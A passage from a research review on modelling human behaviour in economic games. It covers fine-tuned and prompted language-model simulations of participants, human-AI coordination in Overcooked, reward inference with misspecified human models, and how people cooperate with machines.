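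Other kinds of further training have the opposite effect. Binz and colleagues found that language models predict people less well after developers turn them into assistants by training them to follow instructions or reason correctly. The average decline was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following and 0.14 for reasoning. In the Qwen family, the decline from instruction-following training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

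Oh and Gobet used 18 experiments from Psych-201 to test how much model size matters. The table gives average losses for the eight fine-tuned models they focus on, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and for the best model without fine-tuning. The two columns cover different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| | New participants, Psych-101 | Unseen experiments, Psych-201 |
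|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model | 0.509 | 0.788 |
| Worst fine-tuned model | 0.537 | 1.033 |
| Best model without fine-tuning | 0.647 | 0.869 |

On familiar experiments, the small models score almost the same, and several do as well as a reproduction of Centaur, which scored 0.524. On unseen experiments, the gap between the best and the worst is nearly nine times as wide, and larger models are clearly better. All fourteen fine-tuned models in the study beat the best untuned model on Psych-101, but only three did on the unseen experiments. A small model can therefore learn the training experiments thoroughly and still predict new ones worse than a larger model with no behavioural training.

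More data of the same kind would probably not fix this. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of participants while keeping all 160 experiments, the gains for their largest model shrank from 0.016 to 0.008. They suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but did not test this.

Personal details helped the models very little. Binz and colleagues added each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the transcripts where available. Across models, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.02 standard deviations to a gain of 0.02, and it was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. The models also had the person's earlier choices, which may already reveal most of what age or education would. The details could be more useful for predicting a first choice, when there are no earlier ones, and the small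 average effect doesn't rule that out.

### Models trained and tested on games

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people acting alone. Binz and colleagues say that Psych-101 is largely about learning and individual decisions, and list economic games among the areas they hope to add. Centaur's four main tests have no second player, and neither do the slot-machine, card-sorting and judgement tasks that its critics used.

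The original paper contains two exceptions. Centaur predicted choices in a set of economic games better than Llama did, although its training data included no games of that kind. In another study, participants had to predict how other people, or an artificial agent with matched statistics, would act in four economic games. Centaur was right about the people 64 per cent of the time but about the agent only 35 per cent of the time, and human participants had also found the agent harder to predict.

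*Be.FM* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of models trained on games from the start. The training data combine the game records of 68,780 people on the teaching platform MobLab with personality surveys and summaries of economics papers. Xie and colleagues gave the models each game's instructions, drew 1,000 answers and measured how far the answers would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. If half of people give 0 and half give 50, a model that always answers 25 has the right average but a distance of 25.

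| | Llama 3.1 70B | Be.FM 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 25.9 | 6.1 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Trust game, first player | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| Trust game, second player | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| Public-goods game | 11.3 | 3.4 |

Fine-tuning brought the model's answers closer to human play in every role except the responder's. But the training records came from the same platform and the same kinds of game as the test, so the test resembles Centaur's on new participants. It gives little evidence of how Be.FM would do in a family of games it had not trained on.

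*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 other models on 12 tasks, several of them based on MobLab games. In the task closest to the problem of transfer, a model receives a person's choices in some games and must predict her first choice in another. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best model was off by 24.8 points on average, and Centaur by 29.3. If people's choices were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would give an average error of 25. Real choices are not spread evenly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models learned little about individuals from their play in other games.

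Centaur matched populations much better than individuals. Across all tasks, it ranked second of 20 models for distributions and eighteenth for individuals. Its answers varied 93 per cent as much as people's, while those of the leading general-purpose models varied only 53 to 70 per cent as much. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models of their own on records from the same sources as the benchmark, scores for distributions improved by 46 to 63 per cent and those for individuals by only 4 to 12 per cent.

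Centaur's results on the MobLab games also give some idea of whether training on mostly solitary tasks helps with games. The distance between its first-round choices and the human distribution was 16.9, compared with 24.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, a similar model without behavioural training. Two samples of people would differ by about 2. Centaur's advantage over Llama may not come from the human data, however, because Llama 3.3 was trained as an assistant and Centaur's base model was not. DeepSeek V3.2, a general-purpose model not fine-tuned on human choices, also scored 16.9.

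## Prompting a language model to act as the participants

Fine-tuning takes thousands of human records. *Prompted simulation* needs fewer, because the researcher leaves the language model unchanged and prompts it to answer as a described person would. The prompt contains a description, such as "you are self-interested but fair", and the rules of the game. To move to a new game, she keeps the description and replaces the rules. The model then predicts what such a person would do under the new rules, without any refitting.

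The weak point of this method is that it describes participants in words. A guilt parameter has the same meaning in every game because a formula turns it into behaviour, but no formula connects the word "fair" to a contribution of $2. The researcher therefore relies on whatever the model learned about fair people from its training text.

### Prompts that fit only one game

The prompt "offer between 6 and 9 dollars" fits the eight dictators with $20 perfectly but makes no sense for a dictator with $5. Manning and Horton therefore test prompts on a different game from the one used to choose them. If dictators with $5 give 1 or 2 dollars, the first prompt fails the test, while "self-interested but fair" can pass it.

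Overfitting is a bigger danger with prompts than with most formulas, because there are so many prompts to try. An enormous number of sentences would make a model answer with numbers between 6 and 9, and nothing in the $20 data separates the good ones from the bad. Manning and Horton's procedure narrows the choice before any fitting starts:

1. Write candidate prompts based on a theory of what drives behaviour in this kind of game.
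2. Run the candidates on one or more seed games for which human data exist, and find the mixture that best matches people's choices. If one prompt always produces a gift of half and another always produces nothing, and 55 people in 100 gave half, the first prompt gets a weight of 0.55.
3. Keep the weights fixed and test the mixture on different games that the same theory should explain.

Only a mixture that passes the third step goes on to games without human data.

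The main seed game was the basic 11–20 game, and the language model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Without a description, GPT-4o chose 19 in 87 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent of Arad and Rubinstein's subjects. The published results were probably in its training data, but its choices clearly did not reproduce them.

Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts, most of them about levels of reasoning. The best mixture gave 47 per cent of the weight to "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker" and 34 per cent to a similar prompt covering levels 0 to 5. The gap between human and simulated choices, measured by KL divergence (which is zero when the two distributions are identical), fell from 2.7 to 0.3. At 2.7, a typical human choice is about 15 times as common among people as in the simulation, and at 0.3 it is about 1.35 times as common.

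The same mixture also reduced the divergence by 71 per cent in the cycle version of the game and 84 per cent in the costless version. Ten prompts of the form "You always pick 17" matched the choices in the basic game perfectly but predicted both variants worse than GPT-4o did without a description. Prompts naming historical figures didn't fit even the basic game. The best mixture of those was 89 per cent Julius Caesar, and its choices were mostly 19.

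The theory behind the successful prompts is looser than this contrast suggests. One of the ten prompts described a person who picks at random among the lower numbers because she thinks that is the best way to win, which makes little sense in a game that rewards high numbers. This prompt received 11 per cent of the weight. It serves much the same purpose as the error rate in Arad and Rubinstein's model, which accounts for people who asked for 16 or less.

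### A test on 1,500 games

Manning and Horton next generated 883,320 games by varying the permitted numbers, the points for each number, and the size and conditions of the bonus. In one game, two players each choose a number from 5 to 14 and receive that many points minus two. Both get 10 extra points if their numbers differ by exactly 6. Some games reward undercutting, as the original does, and others reward matching the other player or choosing a higher number.

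They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited 4,500 people on Prolific, about three per game. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The mixture fitted to the basic 11–20 game gave people's actual choices a higher probability than each of the main alternatives:

- 1.54 times as high as GPT-4o without a description
- 1.48 times as high as the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model
- 1.38 times as high as Nash equilibrium, with a rule for choosing among equilibria.

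These figures are averages per choice, and the result is impressive for agents fitted to 108 students playing one game. But the prompted agents were only 1.22 times as good as random guessing, so all three alternatives must have done roughly 11 to 21 per cent worse than guessing. The figure of 1.54 is high mostly because the unprompted model predicted people so badly.

The cognitive hierarchy model was also at a disadvantage. Manning and Horton had no data from the new games to fit its average number of steps, so they used 1.5, the value its inventors recommend. With an average of zero steps, the model is the same as random guessing, so refitting that number would have made it fit at least as well as random guessing and cut the agents' lead from 1.48 to 1.22 or less. Even without refitting, Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate of about 0.73 might have done better than 1.5, and their quantal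 level-k model would have been harder to beat. Manning and Horton added the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model after preregistering their analysis.

Other measures show that the agents could partly predict people's choices. Their most common answer matched a person's choice 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent for a random guess.

Because Manning and Horton sampled the games at random, they can give confidence intervals for the agents' average advantage over all 883,320 games, including those nobody played. They need only a few people per game, since the precision of the average depends mainly on the number of games. The games also don't have to be alike, because more variation among them makes the interval wider but not invalid.

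The guarantee covers an average over this population of games, with players like those on Prolific. It doesn't cover the error in any particular game. All 883,320 games are similar, in that two people with the same options each choose a whole number once, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a dictator game, a repeated game or one with three players. A researcher who replaced GPT-4o with another model would also have to repeat the test.

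### Sharing games needed a different prompt

For games about sharing money, Manning and Horton started again with a different theory and different data. In their prompt, they described a person using ratings from 1 to 10 for self-interest, dislike of inequality and concern for the total payoff. They searched for three sets of ratings that together matched the results of six dictator games from an earlier study by Charness and Rabin. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the simulated and human shares choosing an option. The last column gives the error of always predicting an even split, calculated from the human results.

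| | No description | Fitted ratings | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 two-stage games, first player | 52 | 17 | 21 |
| 20 two-stage games, second player | 29 | 15 | 27 |

The ratings carried over well to the second player's choices. For the first player, who has to consider what the second might do, they were only 4 points better than an even split.

The last test used eight new three-player games with 494 people. The fitted ratings reduced the average error from 26 to 21 points. In one game everyone chose the same option, and Manning and Horton describe the splits in the other seven as fairly even. If those splits were within 16 points of 50% on average, predicting an even split for every game would have done as well as the fitted ratings.

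Nobody tested either set of prompts on the other theory's games, so the level-k agents never divided money and the sharing agents never played the 11–20 game. Manning and Horton introduce their method with a move from a dictator game to a public-goods game, but that example is hypothetical.

### Profiles built from people's records

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, did test such moves. They used three families of games:

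- The public-goods games that Alsobay and colleagues ran.
- A bargaining game in which three people trade several types of chips, each knowing only what the chips are worth to her.
- Manning and Horton's money-request games.

One study derived its descriptions of people from what real participants did, rather than inventing them. It first listed 57 features considered important in the literature and defined what counts as evidence for each. One language model then read each participant's record and rated the participant from 0 to 10 on every feature for which the record had direct evidence. Someone who contributed 20, 20 and 18, then dropped to 4 after two others gave nothing, might get an 8 for withdrawing after others behave badly. The profile includes each rating and the evidence for it.

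A second model, GPT-5-mini, played the games using these profiles. Na and colleagues compared the results with human play to find the most useful single feature, then tried adding others one at a time. They kept an addition only if it reduced the error in every planned comparison. In all three families, the search stopped at two features.

They then tested the profiles on new people playing under new rules. In bargaining, for example, the profiles came from games with two or three types of chips, and the test games had four. The score works much like completeness. A score of 0 means no better than an uninformed reference, such as random play, and 100 means as close to the human results as another sample of people would be.

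| | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| Best general-purpose persona | 18.6 | 50.8 | 37.1 |
| One feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Two features | 59.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| All identifiable features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

In the public-goods games, the best single feature was withdrawing after others behaved badly. In bargaining it was a preference for large packages of chips, and in the money-request games it was sensitivity to payoffs. General-purpose personas, which describe things like a person's age, job and survey answers, helped much less.

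The money-request score can be misleading because Na and colleagues pooled all games with the same bonus rule before comparing the distributions. If people ask for the highest number in one game and the lowest in another, and the simulation does the reverse, the pooled distributions match perfectly although both predictions are wrong. When the researchers compared requests game by game, the simulation without a profile was closer to people. Its average distance was 0.27 of the permitted range, compared with 0.32 for the best single feature.

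That second comparison is also biased, because it used one simulated request per game, which favours a model that always gives the typical answer. Suppose 90 per cent of people ask for the top number and 10 per cent for the bottom one. A model that always outputs the top number has an average distance of 0.1, while one that reproduces the human frequencies exactly has 0.18. The profiles may therefore have made the simulated population realistically varied without improving predictions of how people respond to a particular payoff rule.

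### Why one feature was enough

The main reason may be that the features overlap. In the public-goods games, people who withdraw after others free-ride also tend to contribute less on average and vary their contributions more. Several features helped almost equally when used alone, and four of them did better than the chosen one on the new games. When Na and colleagues grouped highly correlated features, only eight distinct candidates remained of the original 19.

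A profile with one feature contains more than one number because it also includes the evidence, which can be a sequence of contributions. A model given the contributions 20, 20, 18 and 4 can infer a good deal about that person besides her tendency to withdraw.

Extra features can hurt performance if they conflict, or if they make the simulated people more alike. Na and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their experiments can't distinguish them from redundancy. The full profile was clearly worse than the single feature only in bargaining. When they divided the bargaining data differently, so that the learning and test games had the same mix of chip types, the full profile scored 81.0 and the best single feature 67.8. More detail may therefore help when the new games resemble the old ones.

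The best feature also changed when Na and colleagues used a different model to write the profiles or play the games. A feature's success shows that it is useful to a particular model, but it is weaker evidence about what drives people.

### Moving profiles between families

Na and colleagues next used profiles from each family to simulate the other two. The table's rows show where the profile came from, and its columns show the game it was used in. All entries are for one-feature profiles. "Clear" means that the 95 per cent interval for the difference from using no profile excludes zero.

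| Profile from | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65.5 | No clear difference | Clear gain |
| Bargaining | Higher, but not clearly | 77.5 | Clear gain |
| Money requests | −68.0, clear loss | No clear difference | 73.5 |

Each family's own profile did best. Public-goods profiles improved simulations of money requests, but money-request profiles made simulations of public-goods games much worse than using no profile. The score of −68.0 corresponds to an average distance of about 0.37 between simulated and human group earnings, on Alsobay and colleagues' scale from 0 (no contributions) to 1 (full contributions). The distance was 0.26 without a profile and 0.15 with the public-goods profile. Adding a second money-request feature raised the score only to −43.4. Profiles containing every feature from either of the other families also scored below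 zero in public-goods games.

Na and colleagues suggest that richer records transfer better. A public-goods record can cover many rounds of choices and messages, while a money-request record usually contains one number. In one of their examples, a person chose 6 from a range of 1 to 6, and the model rated her 9 out of 10 for sensitivity to payoffs based on that choice.

Another explanation is that the same description implies different behaviour in different games. In a money-request game, someone who is sensitive to payoffs avoids giving up points for nothing. In a public-goods game, where each dollar contributed returns less than a dollar to the contributor, the same person has a reason to keep everything. Na and colleagues told the simulator to treat old evidence as uncertain background, but this would not stop it from concluding that a payoff-sensitive person should contribute nothing.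 They did not test this explanation.

### Models that play differently from people

Simulations without a profile fail partly because language models don't play as people do. Teo (2026) compared published human data with results from Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft by an independent researcher. People's contributions gradually fall over a ten-round public-goods game, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every model size.

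The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as people who think ahead might. But they didn't defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo concludes that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then keeps it, without updating its beliefs as the game goes on. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, spread its choices around one level but didn't produce the mixture of levels found among people.

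This conclusion probably doesn't hold for all language models. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models switched to defection in the last round. The conclusion still helps explain why a prompt can improve a simulation. Manning and Horton's mixture supplies the missing variety between people. The best public-goods feature in Na and colleagues' tests describes how someone cuts her contributions after others free-ride, which may be the reaction that the model lacks by default.

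Other models adapt too well to imitate people accurately. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models in rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted 300 rounds against one of 15 simple programs, whose patterns an attentive player could exploit. The strongest language models won more often than people did.

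To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program and keeps the versions that score best. Programs scored higher if they predicted a player's next move well and were easy to read. The best simple programs for people and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar structure. Both kept a running value for each move and tried to predict the opponent. Gemini's program had a more elaborate model of the opponent and also learned from what its unplayed moves would have earned.

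Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a program describes the choices and may not match the process that produced them. Unlike a win rate, though, it shows where simulated participants and people might differ. If a simulated participant tracks opponents more closely than a person would, a researcher could try to correct that in the prompt. But the correction might differ between games, since Teo's models adapted too little in one game and these models adapted too much in another.

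### Better prompts or more data

This evidence could mean that better prompts will extend the range of a simulation. Manning and Horton's results support this reading, since data from one game improved predictions in many different games. Na and colleagues also tested a weak form of transfer between families, choosing each feature for its success in one family and then using it in another. A feature chosen because it helped in both might transfer better.

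The other reading is that each family needs its own data. In Na and colleagues' results, a family's own profile always did best, and one profile borrowed from another family made performance much worse. A researcher could not have foreseen this from the profile's wording, because it described sensitivity to payoffs, which sounds relevant to any game played for money.

Better models might make the question less important. The table shows the results when Na and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play the games instead of GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini wrote the profiles in every case, and the researchers selected the features again for each combination of models.

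| | GPT-5-mini, no profile | GPT-5-mini, selected features | GPT-5.1, no profile | GPT-5.1, selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | −9.3 | 58.6 |
| Bargaining | 40.3 | 53.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 |
| Money requests | 12.2 | 73.5 | 57.2 | 76.3 |

In bargaining, GPT-5.1 needed hardly any help, although about a quarter of its games produced no usable result. It also did much better on money requests. In the public-goods games it scored slightly lower than the smaller model, with or without a profile, and needed the profile just as much. The difference may arise because bargaining scores depend mostly on finding profitable trades, which a more capable model does better, while public-goods scores depend on how people react to free-riders.

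For games about cooperation, the second reading is therefore currently better supported. A prompt can extend a small amount of data to many variants of a game, but it hasn't replaced data from the family itself. To change that conclusion, researchers would have to choose prompts using several families at once, then predict play in a family they had left out better than both the unprompted model and random guessing. The researcher with eight dictators and a common fund could start with a small version of this test by having twenty people play the fund once. That would not be enough data to fit a new model, but it could show whether her prompt is better or worse than none.

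## Using a human model in a machine that has to cooperate

A forecaster only has to predict what people will contribute to a common fund, but a machine that plays with them also has to choose its own contribution. It usually predicts what they will do, plans the response with the highest payoff if that prediction is right, acts, observes what they did, updates its prediction and repeats the process. An error in the human model therefore changes the machine's behaviour, which in turn changes what it observes.

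### A wrong forecast that looks right

Suppose a machine and a person each choose between a joint task and a safe one. Each scores 4 if both choose the joint task, but a player who chooses it alone scores 0. A player who chooses the safe task gets 3 whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the person chooses the joint task with probability p, the machine scores 4p on average by choosing it, so it should cooperate when p is at least 0.75.

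Suppose a model transferred from another game puts the probability that the partner will cooperate at 0.6, when the true figure is 0.85. The machine then values cooperation at 2.4 instead of 3.4, and chooses the safe task, which pays 3. The partner probably cooperates in the first round, earns nothing, and chooses the safe task from then on. If the machine gives its forecast the weight of ten past observations, six of them cooperative, the first round raises its estimate to 7 in 11, or 64 per cent, which is still too low to change its choice. After nine more rounds in which the partner plays safe, the estimate falls to 7 in 20, or 35 per cent. Someone reading the log would conclude that the transferred model was, if anything, too optimistic about this partner, even though its forecast was too low.

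The machine's counts were correct, but they showed how the partner responds to a machine that never cooperates. The machine used them to estimate how often the partner cooperates in general.

Planning more than one round ahead would have avoided the trap. If every partner either cooperates for as long as the machine does or always plays safe, much like the two types in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, opening with cooperation beats playing safe for all n rounds when

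p > 3 / (n + 3)

The threshold is 0.75 for one round, 0.6 for two and 0.23 for ten. With three or more rounds, even a machine using the wrong forecast of 0.6 would have made the correct first move. But this calculation needs a model of how people react to the machine's moves, which is harder to obtain than a cooperation rate.

### What average accuracy hides

A larger forecasting error can do less damage than a smaller one. In the stag hunt, a forecast of 0.99 is 14 percentage points too high but does no harm, because the machine still cooperates, as it should. A forecast of 0.74 is only 11 points too low, but it leads the machine to play safe and lose 0.4 in payoff in the first round alone.

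Planning also tends to favour plans whose value the human model overestimates. Suppose a machine compares ten plans, each worth 3, and its human model misjudges each by a random amount that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 4.5, but the machine will get 3. The more plans it can search through, the more it will overestimate the one it chooses, even though the human model is right on average.

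The same average can also describe populations in which the machine should play differently. An 85 per cent cooperation rate could mean that everyone cooperates 85 per cent of the time, or that 85 people in 100 always cooperate and the other 15 never do. In the first population, the machine earns 3.4 a round by cooperating and has nothing to learn about individuals. In the second, a machine that knew each partner's type would earn 3.85. It can learn a partner's type by cooperating once, which is useful if enough rounds remain to act on it.

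Sometimes several ways of cooperating are equally good and the players only have to pick the same one, as when two people meet in a corridor and can pass on the left or the right. If half the population goes left, a model that gives a 50 per cent probability of going left is accurate, but a machine that relies on it will still collide with about half the people it meets.

### Cooking with people

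Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested how much a human model helps. Self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, had already produced excellent players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the program. But when both players share one score, a partner's mistake hurts both. In one illustration, a machine expects a joint result of 8 with an ideal partner and gets 1 with a real one.

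The test was a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, which earns the team 20 points. There are five kitchens, including one where the cooks constantly get in each other's way and another where neither can finish a soup alone.

The researchers recorded pairs of people playing together and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They split each kitchen's games in half and trained a network on each half to imitate the players' next moves. The machine trained with one of these human models and was tested with the other, which it had not trained with. Each kitchen had its own pair of human models and its own machine, so the study does not show whether a human model from one kitchen would work in another.

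Machines trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the test partner. Machines trained with a cloned human did much better with that partner. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of machine. The machine trained with a cloned human scored higher than the alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. The analysis leaves out 41 games in which people did nothing, stopped early or mostly tested the machine's limits. Including them reduces the advantage over self-play to just short of significance (p = 0.06).

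In two of the kitchens, the cloned humans cooperated much less well with each other than people do, and Carroll and colleagues think these poor models limited the machine's performance there. They warn that cloned humans make errors in situations missing from their training data, and that a learning machine will exploit those errors. Even with competent clones, machines in most kitchens never learned to cook properly if they trained with the clone from the start. These machines left the clone to earn the points, so the researchers began with self-play and introduced the clone gradually.

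In another test, the researchers replaced learning with a planner that searched for the best response to a given human model. The planner did well when its model was an exact copy of the test partner, but when it used the clone from the other half of the data, the pair often got stuck repeating the same moves until time ran out. The researchers blame these loops on having removed all randomness from both players to keep the search manageable. A partner who occasionally did something different would probably have broken many of the loops, so the test probably overstates how sensitive planning is to small errors in the model.

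Real people also learned to move out of the way of machines trained by self-play, which always carried a finished soup along the same route, even when a person was blocking it. A clone does not learn during a game, so a machine trained with one can't learn to make use of a partner who does. The recordings of human pairs include few partners who never give way, so they provide little evidence of how people respond to one.

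The main result has another possible explanation. The clones behave more randomly than a self-trained machine, so training with them may just have prepared the machine for more situations, whether or not the clones resembled people. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because training with a small population of different machines did not help. But they accept that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and later researchers have built machines that train without any human data.

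Later work on the game has clarified what a partner model has to represent. One kitchen has a ring-shaped corridor, which the cooks can walk round in either direction. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that the 25 people in its study followed several conventions there, so a single description of the typical player would not be enough. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the game. When a partner collected only tomatoes, a machine trained without human data added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

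The tests have changed less. *BCR-DRL* (2024) still uses the cloned humans from 2019 as its test partners, and the user study in *CooT* (2025) has people play with seven machines in each of three kitchens. Passing such tests shows that a machine can work with new partners in this game, but not that it could cooperate in another.

### Working out what the partner wants

The partner who wanted tomato soup shows why a machine may need to infer people's goals from their behaviour as well as predict their next moves. The inference depends on the machine's model of how people pursue goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone cannot identify both a person's goals and the mistakes they make in pursuing them. A machine can still make progress by assuming a human model, but then it matters how much harm an error in that model will do.

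A machine can do a lot of harm if it assumes the wrong kind of human mistake. Suppose a person walks to a small reward nearby because she plans only four steps ahead and hasn't noticed a larger one further away. A machine that assumes she sees everything and only makes random errors will conclude that she values the two rewards about equally. In Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), the damage from this kind of mismatch was much greater than any difference the irrationality made when the machine modelled it correctly.

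Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in the human model always causes only a small error in the inferred goal. They assume the machine picks the goal that makes the observed actions most likely under its model. They measure the model's error by KL divergence, and the goal's error by the squared distance between the true and inferred values of its parameters.

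Their first theorem applies to tasks in which actions vary continuously, such as turning a dial. For any set of observed actions, any assumed model and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model stays within the limit but whose goal the machine gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred goal is more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose a person setting a dial that runs from 0 to 1 has an odd habit of stopping at almost exactly 0.4137 when she wants a setting near 0. A machine that sees her stop at 0.4137 wrongly infers that she wants a setting near the middle. Its model of her is still almost perfect on average, because the habit affects only a narrow range of settings, but the one action it saw came from that range. Hong and colleagues point out that such cases are unlikely in practice, because the proof depends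 on people whose quirks coincide exactly with the data.

Their second theorem rules out such people by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with the goal. Roughly, once a rising reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, a further rise cannot make her more likely to choose it again. A constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. The expected error then has a limit:

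expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.1, the expected error is at most 0.4, and halving the divergence lowers that limit to 0.2. A modeller therefore has good reason to keep improving her model, although some improvements may lower the limit without reducing the actual error. The condition also fails in some simple navigation tasks.

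Experiments supported the optimistic result. In small grid worlds, simulated people either planned too little for the future or thought they had more control than they did. The error in the inferred goal grew with the size of these biases, without sudden jumps. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a machine that assumed near-perfect piloting would misplace the pad they were aiming for. The inferred pad position became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect piloting towards one that imitated the players.

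These inferences were easy because the machine knew the form of the goal and had to find only one number, such as the position of the pad. In the last experiment, the clone itself also served as the "true" human, so a perfect model was available. Both theorems assume that the correct human model would identify the goal, so they do not address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They also limit the error in the inferred goal but not the harm from acting on it. Hong and colleagues note that in a new environment, a slight misunderstanding of what someone wants can lead to a serious failure.

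### People treat machines differently

Even a perfect model of how people play with each other could fail when one player is a machine and the other knows it. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a learning program called S++. They told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

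People cooperated in 46 per cent of rounds with the program and 41 per cent with a person. But the program had this advantage only when people thought it was human. Disclosing that it was a machine lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. The difference was not significant in the first round but appeared in the second, whatever the partner had just done, and lasted to the end of the 50 rounds. Telling people that they would do better to treat the program like a human made no difference.

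S++ also went through a milder version of the stag-hunt spiral. It keeps a running estimate of the payoff it can expect, starting at the value of mutual cooperation. The estimate fell as people defected, and fell further when they knew they were playing a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues explain that a lower estimate makes the program less likely to try for mutual cooperation. But people's cooperation with it stayed roughly constant, so cooperation did not collapse.

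People might cooperate less with machines because they expect less cooperation from them, or because they mind exploiting them less. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) compared these explanations in one-shot games with participants in the United States. The machine cooperated as often as people in the same role had. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. In chicken, defecting earns a player more points if the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst result. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the games in Japan. The table shows the percentage of people who cooperated.

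| | US, with a human | US, with a machine | Japan, with a human | Japan, with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74 | 78 | 68 | 79 |
| Trust game, second player | 75 | 34 | 66 | 56 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49 | 36 | 41 | 42 |
| Chicken | 69 | 56 | not run | not run |
| Stag hunt | 86 | 80 | not run | not run |

The American results favour the second explanation. People expected machines to cooperate about as often as humans, and the second player in the trust game already knew that the first had cooperated. Cooperation fell significantly only where people could gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator lowers a player's own payoff, and the drop in cooperation from 86 to 80 per cent could be chance.

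Inequality aversion can describe this pattern if guilt applies less to machines. A second player who cooperates in the trust game gives up 30 points to avoid being 100 ahead, so she will cooperate if her guilt parameter is above 0.3. With no guilt, she would always defect in that game but would still cooperate in the stag hunt if she expected her partner to. American participants said they felt guilty about exploiting people but not machines, which fits this account. But a third of second players still shared with the machine, so a modeller should reduce the parameter rather than set it to zero for everyone.

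The size of the reduction differs between countries. In Japan, neither difference between human and machine partners was statistically significant, and participants who exploited the machine reported much more guilt than their American counterparts (2.5 against 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6). The evidence for a difference between the countries comes mainly from the trust game. The difference in the prisoner's dilemma was in the same direction but was not significant.

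People's behaviour is even harder to model when their partner uses a language model, because they can talk to it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 people played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round, and exchanged messages before choosing. Machines instructed to balance their own interests against the common interest received as much cooperation as human partners did. Purely selfish machines and machines that always cooperated received less.

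People cooperated most with partners that occasionally broke their promises, as the successful machines did. This is only a correlation, since the types of machine differed in other ways. But it fits the trust-game finding that people are willing to take advantage of a machine that will cooperate regardless of what they do.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found much less exploitation when people kept the same partner. In their experiment, 234 students played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. Without communication, people cooperated with GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, in 49 per cent of rounds. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round raised it to 85 per cent. When they could chat in the same way, people cooperated about 8 percentage points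 less with other people than with GPT-5.2, although the gap was no longer statistically clear in the last three games.

The two experiments are compatible if how people treat a machine depends on whether it can retaliate. Wang and colleagues' machines met each person once, while GPT-5.2 met the same person again and punished defection for longer than people do. Anwar and Georgalos did not run human pairs without chat, so their experiment can't show whether people who couldn't chat would have treated machines worse than they treated humans. The human pairs also played at a different university from the people who chatted with the machine, and had less time to talk.

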